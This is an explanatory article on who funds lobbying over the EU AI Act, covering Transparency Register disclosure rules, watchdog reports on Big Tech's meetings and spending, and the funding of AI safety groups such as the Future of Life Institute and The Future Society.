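# Who funds the lobbying over the EU AI Act? Big Tech, AI safety groups and the Transparency Register

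## What must lobbyists in Brussels disclose about their money?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The duties in the proposal depended mainly on how a system was used, with few for an ordinary chatbot and many for software that screens job applicants. This design was a poor fit for models that can be used for almost anything. National governments, which amend EU laws in the Council of the EU, added provisions on such general-purpose AI in 2022. The European Parliament went further in its position of June 2023, which included duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for these models. The three institutions negotiated the text in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since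 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office for this work.

Big Tech, here mainly Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple, lobbied on the text throughout. Its most persistent critics in Brussels are Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl, a similar German organisation. AI safety groups, non-profits concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI, also lobbied. They included the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation whose open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and The Future Society, a Boston non-profit that works on AI governance. Critics link such groups to effective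 altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk.

Critics said both camps' finances were not transparent enough. The public's information came largely from the Transparency Register, a database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their aims, staff and finances.

### Who registers, and why

The Parliament and the Commission opened the register in 2011. Its present rules come from the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which they signed with the Council and which took effect on 1 July 2021. Such an agreement binds only its signatories. They can promise to keep unregistered lobbyists out of certain meetings, but they cannot impose fines or force anyone to register.

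Registration is therefore formally voluntary, and each institution decides which forms of access to reserve for registrants. A 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, describes the rules around the time of the AI Act talks. Commissioners, their cabinets (private offices) and the Commission's directors-general could meet only registered lobbyists, and most outside organisations had to register to sit on a Commission expert group. The Parliament required registration for a long-term access badge, for speaking at a committee hearing and, from July 2023, for co-hosting or speaking at events on its premises. The Council required it for meeting the most senior officials of its secretariat and for attending its briefings and public events. Organisations that did not need any of this access could lobby without registering.

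The definition of lobbying is much wider than the list of reserved activities. The 2021 agreement covers anything done to influence EU policy or legislation, including open letters, position papers, grassroots campaigns and research, so a safety group's policy report counts just as a company's meeting with a commissioner does. Replies to direct and specific requests from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise are exempt, which matters a good deal in a technical field. Spontaneous encounters, purely social meetings and the efforts of individuals acting strictly for themselves are also exempt.

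### What goes on the form

Every registrant lists the EU laws it targets, its memberships and affiliations, any EU grants towards its running costs, and the number of people who lobby for it, in full-time equivalents. The other financial information it must disclose depends on whose interests it represents.

A company or trade association estimates what it spent on influencing the EU institutions in its last closed financial year. It reports this lobby budget as a band, not an exact figure. The lowest band is "less than €10,000". Bands are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, then widen in stages. The top band is "€10 million or more", so a company that spends €10 million can report the same band as one that spends €25 million.

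According to the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, a company's estimate of its lobbying costs should include salaries, a share of office costs, advocacy campaigns and advertising, events, travel, consultants and part of its trade association fees. If an association spends 60% of its time on lobbying, its members count 60% of their fees. The association also declares its own lobbying costs, which those fees help to pay. The guidelines allow this double counting so that nobody understates their spending, but it makes entries harder to add together. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) gives Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's total for 2025 as nearly €382 million. That total covers both companies and sector organisations, so it may include some fees twice.

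Companies report a single yearly sum for all their EU lobbying. They name the laws they target but do not divide the money among them, so nobody can work out from the register what any company spent on the AI Act alone. Google's budget band, for example, covers its work on advertising, competition and copyright as well as on AI.

Consultancies and law firms that lobby for others must name each client, the laws concerned and a band for the revenue. The client names the firm in turn, with a band for the cost. (The agreement's term for these firms is "intermediaries". They have nothing to do with the intermediary funders discussed below.)

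Non-commercial registrants, which declare that they represent no commercial interests, fill in a different form. They give their exact total budget and tick their main types of funding. Under the 2021 agreement, they must also disclose a contributor's name and the amount given if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of their total budget. In the guidelines' examples, a €15,000 gift to an organisation with a budget of €1 million can stay anonymous, because it is only 1.5% of the budget, but the same gift to an organisation with a budget of €100,000 must be disclosed. Several gifts from one donor in the same year count as one.

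For any group with a budget above €100,000, then, only the 10% test matters, so the disclosure threshold rises with the budget. A group with a €2 million budget can take up to €200,000 from a donor without naming them, and one with a €10 million budget can take up to €1 million. A group with ten equal donors doesn't have to name any of them. The rule also covers only direct contributors. If a rich individual gives through a foundation or fund that passes on other people's money, naming the foundation or fund is enough.

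The division between the two forms dates from 20 September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Under the previous agreement, from 2014, all registrants, including charities, estimated their lobbying costs. Existing registrants had until 30 April 2022 to move to the new form. LobbyFacts, a website run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, republishes and archives register entries, so older lobby budgets are still easy to find there.

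The headline figures for the two camps therefore measure different things. A company's figure covers only its lobbying, while a charity's covers everything it does in any country, including work unrelated to Brussels. Both must also report their number of full-time lobbying posts, which is the nearest thing to a common measure, although each registrant makes its own estimate.

Registrants also choose their own category, which should reflect the organisation's main purpose, whatever its legal form. A non-profit association of profit-making firms therefore belongs with the companies. In the auditors' data from October 2022, 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants listed as "NGOs, platforms, networks and similar" had declared that they promoted their own or their members' interests, and so named no funders. The auditors treated this as a risk of concealment, and the number alone doesn't establish much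 more. Some of those networks may well represent businesses, and registrants that declare such interests must disclose a lobbying budget instead. But the auditors found no evidence that anyone had systematically checked the choices of NGOs that registered before the 2021 agreement.

A new organisation can register as "newly formed" and leave out most financial data until it has closed a full financial year, for at most 24 months.

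### Who checks, and what happens to a false entry

A joint secretariat of officials from the three institutions runs the register. In 2022 the secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants. Registrants remain responsible for the accuracy of what they enter, but since the 2021 agreement the secretariat has had to approve each new entry before publication. It also checks some existing entries, and between 2019 and 2022 it checked about a third of registrants a year.

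Anyone can file a complaint, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant then has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate or incomplete information and the registrant corrects it within that time, the secretariat must close the case and keep the registrant on the register. A company that understated its lobbying budget, or a charity that left out a donor, can therefore avoid removal by correcting its entry in time. For serious breaches, the secretariat can remove the registrant, bar it from returning for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the measure. German authorities, by contrast, can fine lobbyists up to €50,000 for intentionally breaking the national register's rules.

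The secretariat removed an average of 990 entries a year between 2019 and 2022, nearly all after routine checks or missed annual updates. The European Court of Auditors counted only six removals that followed complaints and investigations, and one ban. When presenting its report, the court also cited the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies and had recently found maladministration, concluding that the secretariat failed to carry out meaningful investigations. In a reply to the Ombudsman, the European Parliament's *Actions taken by the Transparency Register Secretariat*, the secretariat described its investigations as thorough, with requests for documents and cross-checks against official company databases. It also agreed to clarify its guidance on affiliations. The reply does not include a count of how often such checks uncover a false declaration.

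Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), three officials who work on the register, report in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* that its secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024. In 2025, up to mid-November, it checked over 6,000 new applications but only a little over 1,800 existing entries. The secretariat seems to have been busy with newcomers, while most of the companies and groups that lobbied on the AI Act were already in the database.

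The auditors had also criticised the secretariat for working without rules of procedure, and a set has been on the Transparency Register's *Documents* page since August 2026. The agreement itself has not changed, so the donor thresholds and the lack of fines remain. The agreement was due for review by July 2025, but national delegations saw no need to revise it, according to a note in the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025) file.

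### Contacts that leave no public trace

Besides the money itself, outsiders want to know whom it reached. The rules on disclosing this have changed considerably since the AI Act talks.

| Who meets the lobbyist | Rule for most of 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners, cabinets, directors-general | Registered lobbyists only; must publish meetings | Must publish minutes too |
| Commission directors and heads of unit | No duty | Registered lobbyists only; must publish meetings and minutes |
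| Other Commission staff | No duty | No duty |
| MEPs who chair committees or lead on a law | Must publish scheduled meetings | Same |
| Other MEPs, and all MEPs' assistants | No duty | Must publish scheduled meetings from 1 November 2023 |
| Managers in the Parliament's administration | No duty | Registered lobbyists only; must publish meetings, from 1 September 2025 |
| Top officials of the Council's secretariat | Registered lobbyists only; no duty to publish | Same |
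| Member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies | Registered lobbyists only, with meetings published, around their country's Council presidency | Same |
| Other national diplomats | No duty | No duty |

The Parliament's rule that all MEPs must publish their meetings with lobbyists took effect in November 2023, too late for most of the AI Act. MEPs had adopted their position in June, and only the last weeks of the trilogues remained. Before November, only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the MEPs who steer a law through) and shadow rapporteurs (their counterparts from the other political groups) had to publish their meetings. Other MEPs could talk to Microsoft or FLI and then table amendments without disclosing the conversation, and assistants didn't have to disclose theirs either.

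In 2023, lobbyists could meet Commission officials below director-general, who do much of the drafting, without registering. The Transparency Register (2024) announced in December 2024 that lobbyists must now register before meeting any Commission manager, down to head of unit. The European Parliament (2025) adopted a similar rule for its own managers in May 2025, but let the political groups, whose advisers help MEPs negotiate laws, decide whether to apply it.

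The Council has changed least, because governments have made only a political declaration, which covers a country's ambassador and deputy ambassador during its six-month presidency and the six months before. In the second half of 2023 it covered the ambassadors and deputies of Spain and Belgium. It did not cover those of France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding rules for foundation models that November, or any of the attachés who negotiated the AI Act line by line. On 2 December 2026 the Council agreed its position on a draft directive that concerns only lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries.

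Even those who must publish their meetings with lobbyists do not have to publish every contact. In 2023 the Commission counted video calls as meetings but not one-to-one phone calls, and none of the institutions counted emails. The meeting lists on LobbyFacts, which journalists and campaigners often use, cover only commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general. The site also warned in July 2024 that some meetings appeared twice. A count based on these lists therefore omits all contact with the Parliament, the Council and lower-ranking Commission staff, and may be slightly too high for the officials it covers.

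## What did the 2023 reports find about Big Tech's lobbying?

Corporate Europe Observatory published two investigations into lobbying on the AI Act in 2023, one in February and one in November. In September, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl updated their estimate of what the technology industry spends on lobbying in Brussels.

### February: 1,012 meetings

The first investigation, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), came out when the Council had settled its position on the AI Act and the Parliament was still debating. It drew on freedom-of-information documents, interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and MEPs' published lists of lobby meetings.

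The documents show that Google and Microsoft wanted to keep general-purpose AI out of the law, or at least out of its strictest category. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It wanted the duties to fall on businesses that adapt a model to a risky purpose. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI because a developer who doesn't know how a tool will be used can't meet requirements written for high-risk uses. Schyns objected that this would make smaller European firms bear almost all the costs of compliance instead of the model's developer.

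Parltrack, a project that collects the Parliament's data, gathered records of 35,287 lobby meetings that MEPs had published by mid-January 2023. Of these, 1,012 had descriptions that mentioned AI or the Parliament's committee on AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of these 1,012 meetings and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most, with 28, ahead of the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

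The 56% includes meetings with companies outside Big Tech, such as Siemens, with 12, Bosch, with nine, and many firms with only one or two. Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 meetings, about 5% of the total, compared with 38 for BEUC and the digital rights groups EDRi and AlgorithmWatch combined. The count starts in 2019, so some of the meetings took place before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

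Schyns acknowledged gaps in MEPs' reporting of their meetings, which was largely voluntary. Some MEPs who were required to publish their meetings did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. No one in the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI. These gaps matter because the parties met different people. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings but only 23% of those with civil society.

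Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the negotiations would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI, and called this a victory for the tech giants. Four months later the Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. Google and Meta did not respond to questions for the report, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request.

### September: €113 million for all digital policy

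The spending estimate uses a method from *The Lobby Network*, in which Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) first added up the industry's lobby budgets. They searched the Transparency Register for companies with an interest in the digital economy and kept those that sell digital goods or services, such as hardware, software, telecoms and online platforms. They then added members of the main technology trade associations, and left out banks, publishers, broadcasters and most consultancies. For each entry they took the lower end of the declared cost band, or the middle if it was the lowest band. The total was €97 million a year for 612 companies and business associations.

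By September 2023, total lobbying spending had risen to €113 million and the number of companies and associations to 651, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*. The ten biggest spenders spent €40 million of that. Meta had increased its budget from €5.5 million to €8 million, and Apple had doubled its budget to €7 million.

Using the lower end of each band lowers the estimate, but counting association fees twice raises it. Bank and colleagues also warned that much lobbying of national governments is missing and that some entries are one or two years old.

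The total covers all EU digital policy, and a good part of it comes from companies with little stake in foundation models. Vodafone and the chipmaker Qualcomm, for example, were among the ten biggest spenders in 2021. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless presented the rise as coinciding with the plan to regulate general-purpose AI. The dates match only roughly. Apple's €7 million was its budget for 2022, and ChatGPT did not come out until November of that year.

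### November: the trilogue papers

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* appeared during the trilogues. It repeated the count of MEPs' meetings for 2023, up to 12 October, and added meetings of senior Commission officials.

| Whose meetings on AI | Period | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs (February report) | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
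| MEPs (November report) | January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials (November report) | 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, nearly as many as all civil society groups combined. Meetings in the Parliament peaked at 67 in March, the month the two MEPs leading on the law proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was new among the top lobbyists and met MEPs seven times during the year.

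Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers from the Swedish government that Sweden and other member states had received. Google wrote in early September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not yet on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed both a duty to disclose copyrighted training material and the proposed reporting on environmental impact.

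Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format that the negotiators used. Three columns held the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. The fourth, where the negotiators would write their compromise, held Meta's wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles, with reasons. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that few charities could afford to produce such a document. The table is good evidence of Meta's resources, but it doesn't show whether any government used it.

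The most serious allegation is Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogue talks. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft argued that the Act should focus only on "the most capable category of models". Four days later the press reported that negotiators were considering a tiered approach, with the heaviest duties on "very capable foundation models". Inside knowledge is plausible, since trilogue drafts circulate among many officials. But Google had asked for a focus on the most capable models more than a month earlier, so Microsoft could have arrived at the phrase without a leak. The two companies also wanted different things by then. Within days of Microsoft's paper, Google called on the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models altogether.

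### Start-up groups with Big Tech sponsors

Some of the lobbying came from organisations whose names suggest other interests. In September 2022 BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, promoted a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked small firms in his network to sign it. His organisation advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for them.

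Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it says they have no vote. It said that it consults its member associations on all its positions, and that many European start-ups would themselves fall under the rules. BSA answered that the rules would burden developers of every size and discourage AI development in the EU.

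Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber have been members of SME Connect, a network for small and medium-sized enterprises. Schyns asked Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, about the network's role. Voss replied that it only brings people together and takes no position of its own, and that the Transparency Register lists the large companies among the network's "Friends of SMEs".

Three Social Democrat MEPs, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, had already complained to the Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers. Their complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, they also filed formal complaints against eight companies and groups, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Allied for Startups and SME Connect. As of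 February 2023, Schyns knew of no public follow-up. LobbyControl (2025) stated that Allied for Startups had under-reported its lobby budget for years and had to act after the two watchdogs complained.

"Covert" is only partly right, because Allied for Startups named its sponsors on its website, where lawmakers could find them. However, Bank and colleagues wrote that Google and Facebook became more open about these ties only under public pressure. A lawmaker who saw only the name on a letter would probably have taken the group for an independent voice of small firms. Meta used a similar method in September 2024 with "EU needs AI", an open letter presented as representing European businesses. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

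Before drafting the AI Act, the Commission took advice from a group of 52 experts. Nearly half represented businesses, and Schyns counted nine more, from universities and civil society, who had funding ties to Big Tech. One of the nine, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. He also worked at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank with Big Tech funders. CEPS later led a study for the Commission's impact assessment of the law. Renda has said he saw no conflict of interest, as has Luciano Floridi, another member of the group, who joined an advisory council at Google.

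### Did the access bring influence?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and the talks nearly broke down. Corporate Europe Observatory's December statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, called this turnaround "the result of Big Tech’s intense lobbying". As evidence it cited visits by the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and industry's share of the Commission's meetings. But the Commission's meetings are weak evidence of why the three governments changed their position.

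*Byte by byte* had offered a better explanation a few weeks earlier. France wanted its own AI industry and had put its hopes in Mistral AI, a start-up that launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and later ran its EU relations. He wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European large language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules from 150 European companies. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million to develop European models. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, told French, German and Italian officials and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

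Corporate Europe Observatory stressed these companies' American connections. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of its major investors. Aleph Alpha's founder had worked at Apple, and the company had partnerships with Oracle, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard. But both start-ups built the kind of model that the rules would cover, so they had their own reasons to object, and these connections don't make them agents of Big Tech. Mistral also had a former minister lobbying for it. The start-ups' lobbying may well have worked, and on this point it helped Google and Microsoft too, but it was still mainly an effort by European challengers with sympathetic governments.

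Bank and colleagues found that industry had 75% of more than 270 meetings with the Commission on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. Both laws passed, so having most of the meetings did not let industry block rules it disliked, and the watchdogs now want the laws enforced ambitiously. But access on AI was unusually one-sided. According to Table.Media figures quoted by LobbyControl, NGOs had 22% of all meetings with commissioners' cabinets in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. Civil society had 12% of senior officials' meetings on AI in 2023.

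Lobbying may also have softened the Parliament's position. After the rush of meetings in March 2023, MEPs dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default and chose lighter duties for foundation models. The order of events fits Corporate Europe Observatory's account, but it also fits an ordinary compromise, since right-wing MEPs such as Voss had openly opposed the idea from the start.

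*Byte by byte*, published before the final deal, described weaker rules, no rules for foundation models and a postponed AI Act as outcomes that would each suit Big Tech. In December the negotiators agreed on a law that included duties for general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

The industry's lobby spending reached €151 million in October 2025, a third more than in 2023, according to the two watchdogs' latest update, summarised in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The number of companies and associations had grown to 733 (TechCentral.ie, 2025), and AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of the year, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple together spent a little over €35 million in 2025, according to *Innovation or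 irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals. That is less than a quarter of the total, though some headlines attributed all of it to Big Tech.

The main dispute over general-purpose AI had by then moved to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, reported that nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but only companies that develop models could attend special workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The others submitted questions through an app, where participants voted on them, and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed"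 model developers.

This investigation has stronger evidence of influence than the 2023 reports because it shows a specific request followed by a matching edit. The second draft required developers to assess and reduce the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this risk to become optional, and it was optional in the third draft. The copyright chapter also changed in their favour. For example, a duty to check other parties' datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The chairs may have had other reasons for these changes. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access.

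The industry didn't get everything it wanted. When the final Code came out in July 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained in its statement *AI Act* (2025) of "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Trade associations complain about most rules, so this is limited evidence.

The investigation also found that all three organisations the Commission had hired to help with the Code had ties to model developers. Of the two consultancies, Wavestone was a Microsoft partner and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several developers. CEPS's paying members included Big Tech companies. Wavestone did not answer questions about conflicts of interest, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the watchdogs consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to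 a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the watchdogs had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and other digital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the proposals with the industry's lobby papers. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) found that seven of the eight main changes closely matched Big Tech's positions. Under one of them, companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk would no longer have to enter it in a public database, as the trade associations DigitalEurope and Dot Europe had asked. Meta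 and others had asked for a delay to the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A match between a lobby paper and a proposal cannot show who persuaded the Commission, especially when several lobbies want the same thing. The watchdogs concede this about the eighth change, which loosens the limits on automated decisions about people, and they think insurers' lobbying was decisive in that case.

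DigitalEurope (2026) rejected the label "Big Tech". It has 120 corporate members from many industries, and each has one vote and pays the same fee. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to the allegations, and CCIA declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* page on the dispute.

In the same analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl make a misleading comparison of Meta's meetings with far-right MEPs. They report 38 meetings since the 2024 election and one in the whole previous term. Ordinary MEPs did not have to publish their meetings for most of that earlier term, so some of the increase, perhaps much of it, comes from better disclosure.

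The watchdogs' newest figures, from June 2026, cover only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million. LobbyControl counts 23 of these in the technology sector, with a combined €73 million. Amazon now declares €9 million and Apple €8 million, and Meta has reached the top band of €10 million or more. The €73 million total isn't comparable with the 2025 figure of €151 million, which included hundreds of smaller budgets. The register can also be unreliable. In the same dataset, at least 16 of the 189 businesses and associations that declared €1 million or more had entered implausibly high sums.

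## Who pays for the AI safety groups, and what have they disclosed?

Since 2021 FLI has relied almost entirely on one gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. The Future Society, which is much smaller, named five contributors for 2023, but most of its money came through organisations whose names don't reveal the original donor.

### What the press reported

Politico wrote about the billionaires funding FLI's work in Brussels in September 2021, a few months after the group opened its office there. In November 2022 it ran a longer article on FLI's "Musk-backed lobbyists", according to a summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site. The article named three wealthy backers: Elon Musk, Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It linked FLI to effective altruism. It also quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, who called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and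 credited them with legal and technical expertise, though he found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

Readers of that article knew that Buterin was a donor but not how much he had given. The amount became widely known only when Politico published *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). FLI had already disclosed the gift in a 2023 Transparency Register filing, which valued it at €603 million, and it told Bordelon that the final value was $665.8 million. FLI therefore disclosed its main donor in the register before the AI Act was finished, but about two years after the gift, and few people noticed.

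Tax filings and accounts can confirm or refute claims about money, but claims about effective altruism are often not about money. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in the MLex article *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to the movement, and that its focus on catastrophic risks is gaining influence there. These claims concern who enforces the AI Act and what they believe, and could be true even if no donor had paid for anything. Williams (2026), by contrast, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

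### What happened to Buterin's gift

At the end of 2020 FLI was a small charity with assets of $2.4 million. It had raised less than half a million dollars that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its US tax filings. In May 2021 Buterin gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a volatile joke cryptocurrency that someone had apparently given him days earlier. His gift made up 99% of what FLI raised in 2021.

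| Year | Contributions to FLI | Largest contributor | FLI's spending, including grants | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | Buterin, $665.8 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | Not named | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | Lightcone Foundation, $4.25 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | Lightcone Foundation, $21.05 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
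| 2025 | $45.2 million | Lightcone Foundation, $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

FLI never had the gift's full $665.8 million to spend. It lost $124 million on asset sales in 2021, presumably because the price of Shiba Inu fell while FLI was selling. It lost another $151 million on investments in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. Together these losses equal about two-fifths of the gift's original value, so the headline figure of $660 million is right for the gift but much too high for the fund FLI ended up with.

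In 2022, FLI gave away $372.7 million, most of what was left. It used $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a directory of grant-makers. Another $25 million set up the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. These two grants make up half of the total.

FLI told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other non-profits that mainly manage assets, so the fund may have received much of the other half. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The charity legally owns the money, but the account holder recommends where it should go, and a recipient may see only the charity's name. FLI called the arrangement a "routine setup for nonprofits managing large resources".

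The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) omitted almost all of this. It mentioned Buterin's "large and unconditional donation" without giving the amount, and put FLI's spending on activities at $4.4 million. Its selection of grants included $1.1 million for a biodiversity project but not the $162.6 million for Lightcone. FLI reported the transfers in its public US tax filings, so it didn't conceal them, but anyone who relied on the annual report would have badly misjudged the scale of FLI's finances.

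### The Lightcone Foundation

Lightcone has since paid some of the money back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. These sums match the investments that the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record as contributions in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year show that 99% of its revenue came from one donor. All other donors together gave about $37,000.

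Lightcone's funding can be traced almost all the way back to Buterin. Lightcone's first tax return, for 2022, is on Siviq, a website that republishes US tax filings. It shows that all the contributions Lightcone received that year came from related organisations, and the total exactly matches the founding grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Nearly all of FLI's money came from Buterin. According to FLI's *Finances* page, "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025, and part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment.

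FLI doesn't say outright that Lightcone's grants are Buterin's money, so this is an inference. Lightcone has also earned investment income and may have found other donors since 2022, but most of the $45.2 million probably came from Buterin.

FLI depends on a single donor, Lightcone, which FLI's own leaders have helped to run. Lightcone's four directors in 2022 were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's five-member board, and Lightcone classed only one of them as independent. FLI's accounts for 2025 still list Aguirre, its executive director, on Lightcone's board. This overlap protects FLI from threats to withdraw funding, but it also frees FLI's leaders from having to persuade outside funders that their work is any good.

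The transfer changed whose name appears in lobby registers. FLI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, *Future of Life Institute* (2026), names Lightcone as its only donor for 2025, with an unrestricted gift of about €38.46 million. The EU register's rules also allow FLI to name Lightcone rather than Buterin. A reader of the German entry would need US tax filings to trace the money from Lightcone to Buterin.

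There is no evidence that FLI created Lightcone for this purpose, and FLI still calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" on its website. It also attached its audited accounts, which disclose its ties to Lightcone, to the German entry. The rest of the entry is less informative. FLI lists three people who lobby for it in Germany but declares no lobbying costs and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025. Those figures can be right only if the three did very little lobbying there that year.

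### The Future Society's five contributors

The Future Society declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 in a register entry that LobbyFacts archived in September 2024. Its five named contributors supplied about 96% of that sum.

| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| FLI | €365,000 | 18% |
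| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The Future Society disclosed slightly more than the rules required by naming the McGovern Foundation, which contributed less than 10% of its budget. DALHAP and Laidir supplied just over half of the budget, but the entry gives no information about who owns DALHAP or who finances Laidir. DALHAP's name suggests a company that invests a private fortune, but that is a guess.

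The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs donor-advised funds for many people and organisations. Lightcone set one up there with $10 million in 2022 and has since paid in more. Some of the €377,000 that The Future Society received from the foundation could therefore have come from people or organisations connected to FLI, on top of the €365,000 that FLI gave directly. It could just as well have come from someone with no connection to FLI. The entry doesn't identify the original donors of the money from the community foundation, DALHAP and Laidir, which makes up 70% of the budget.

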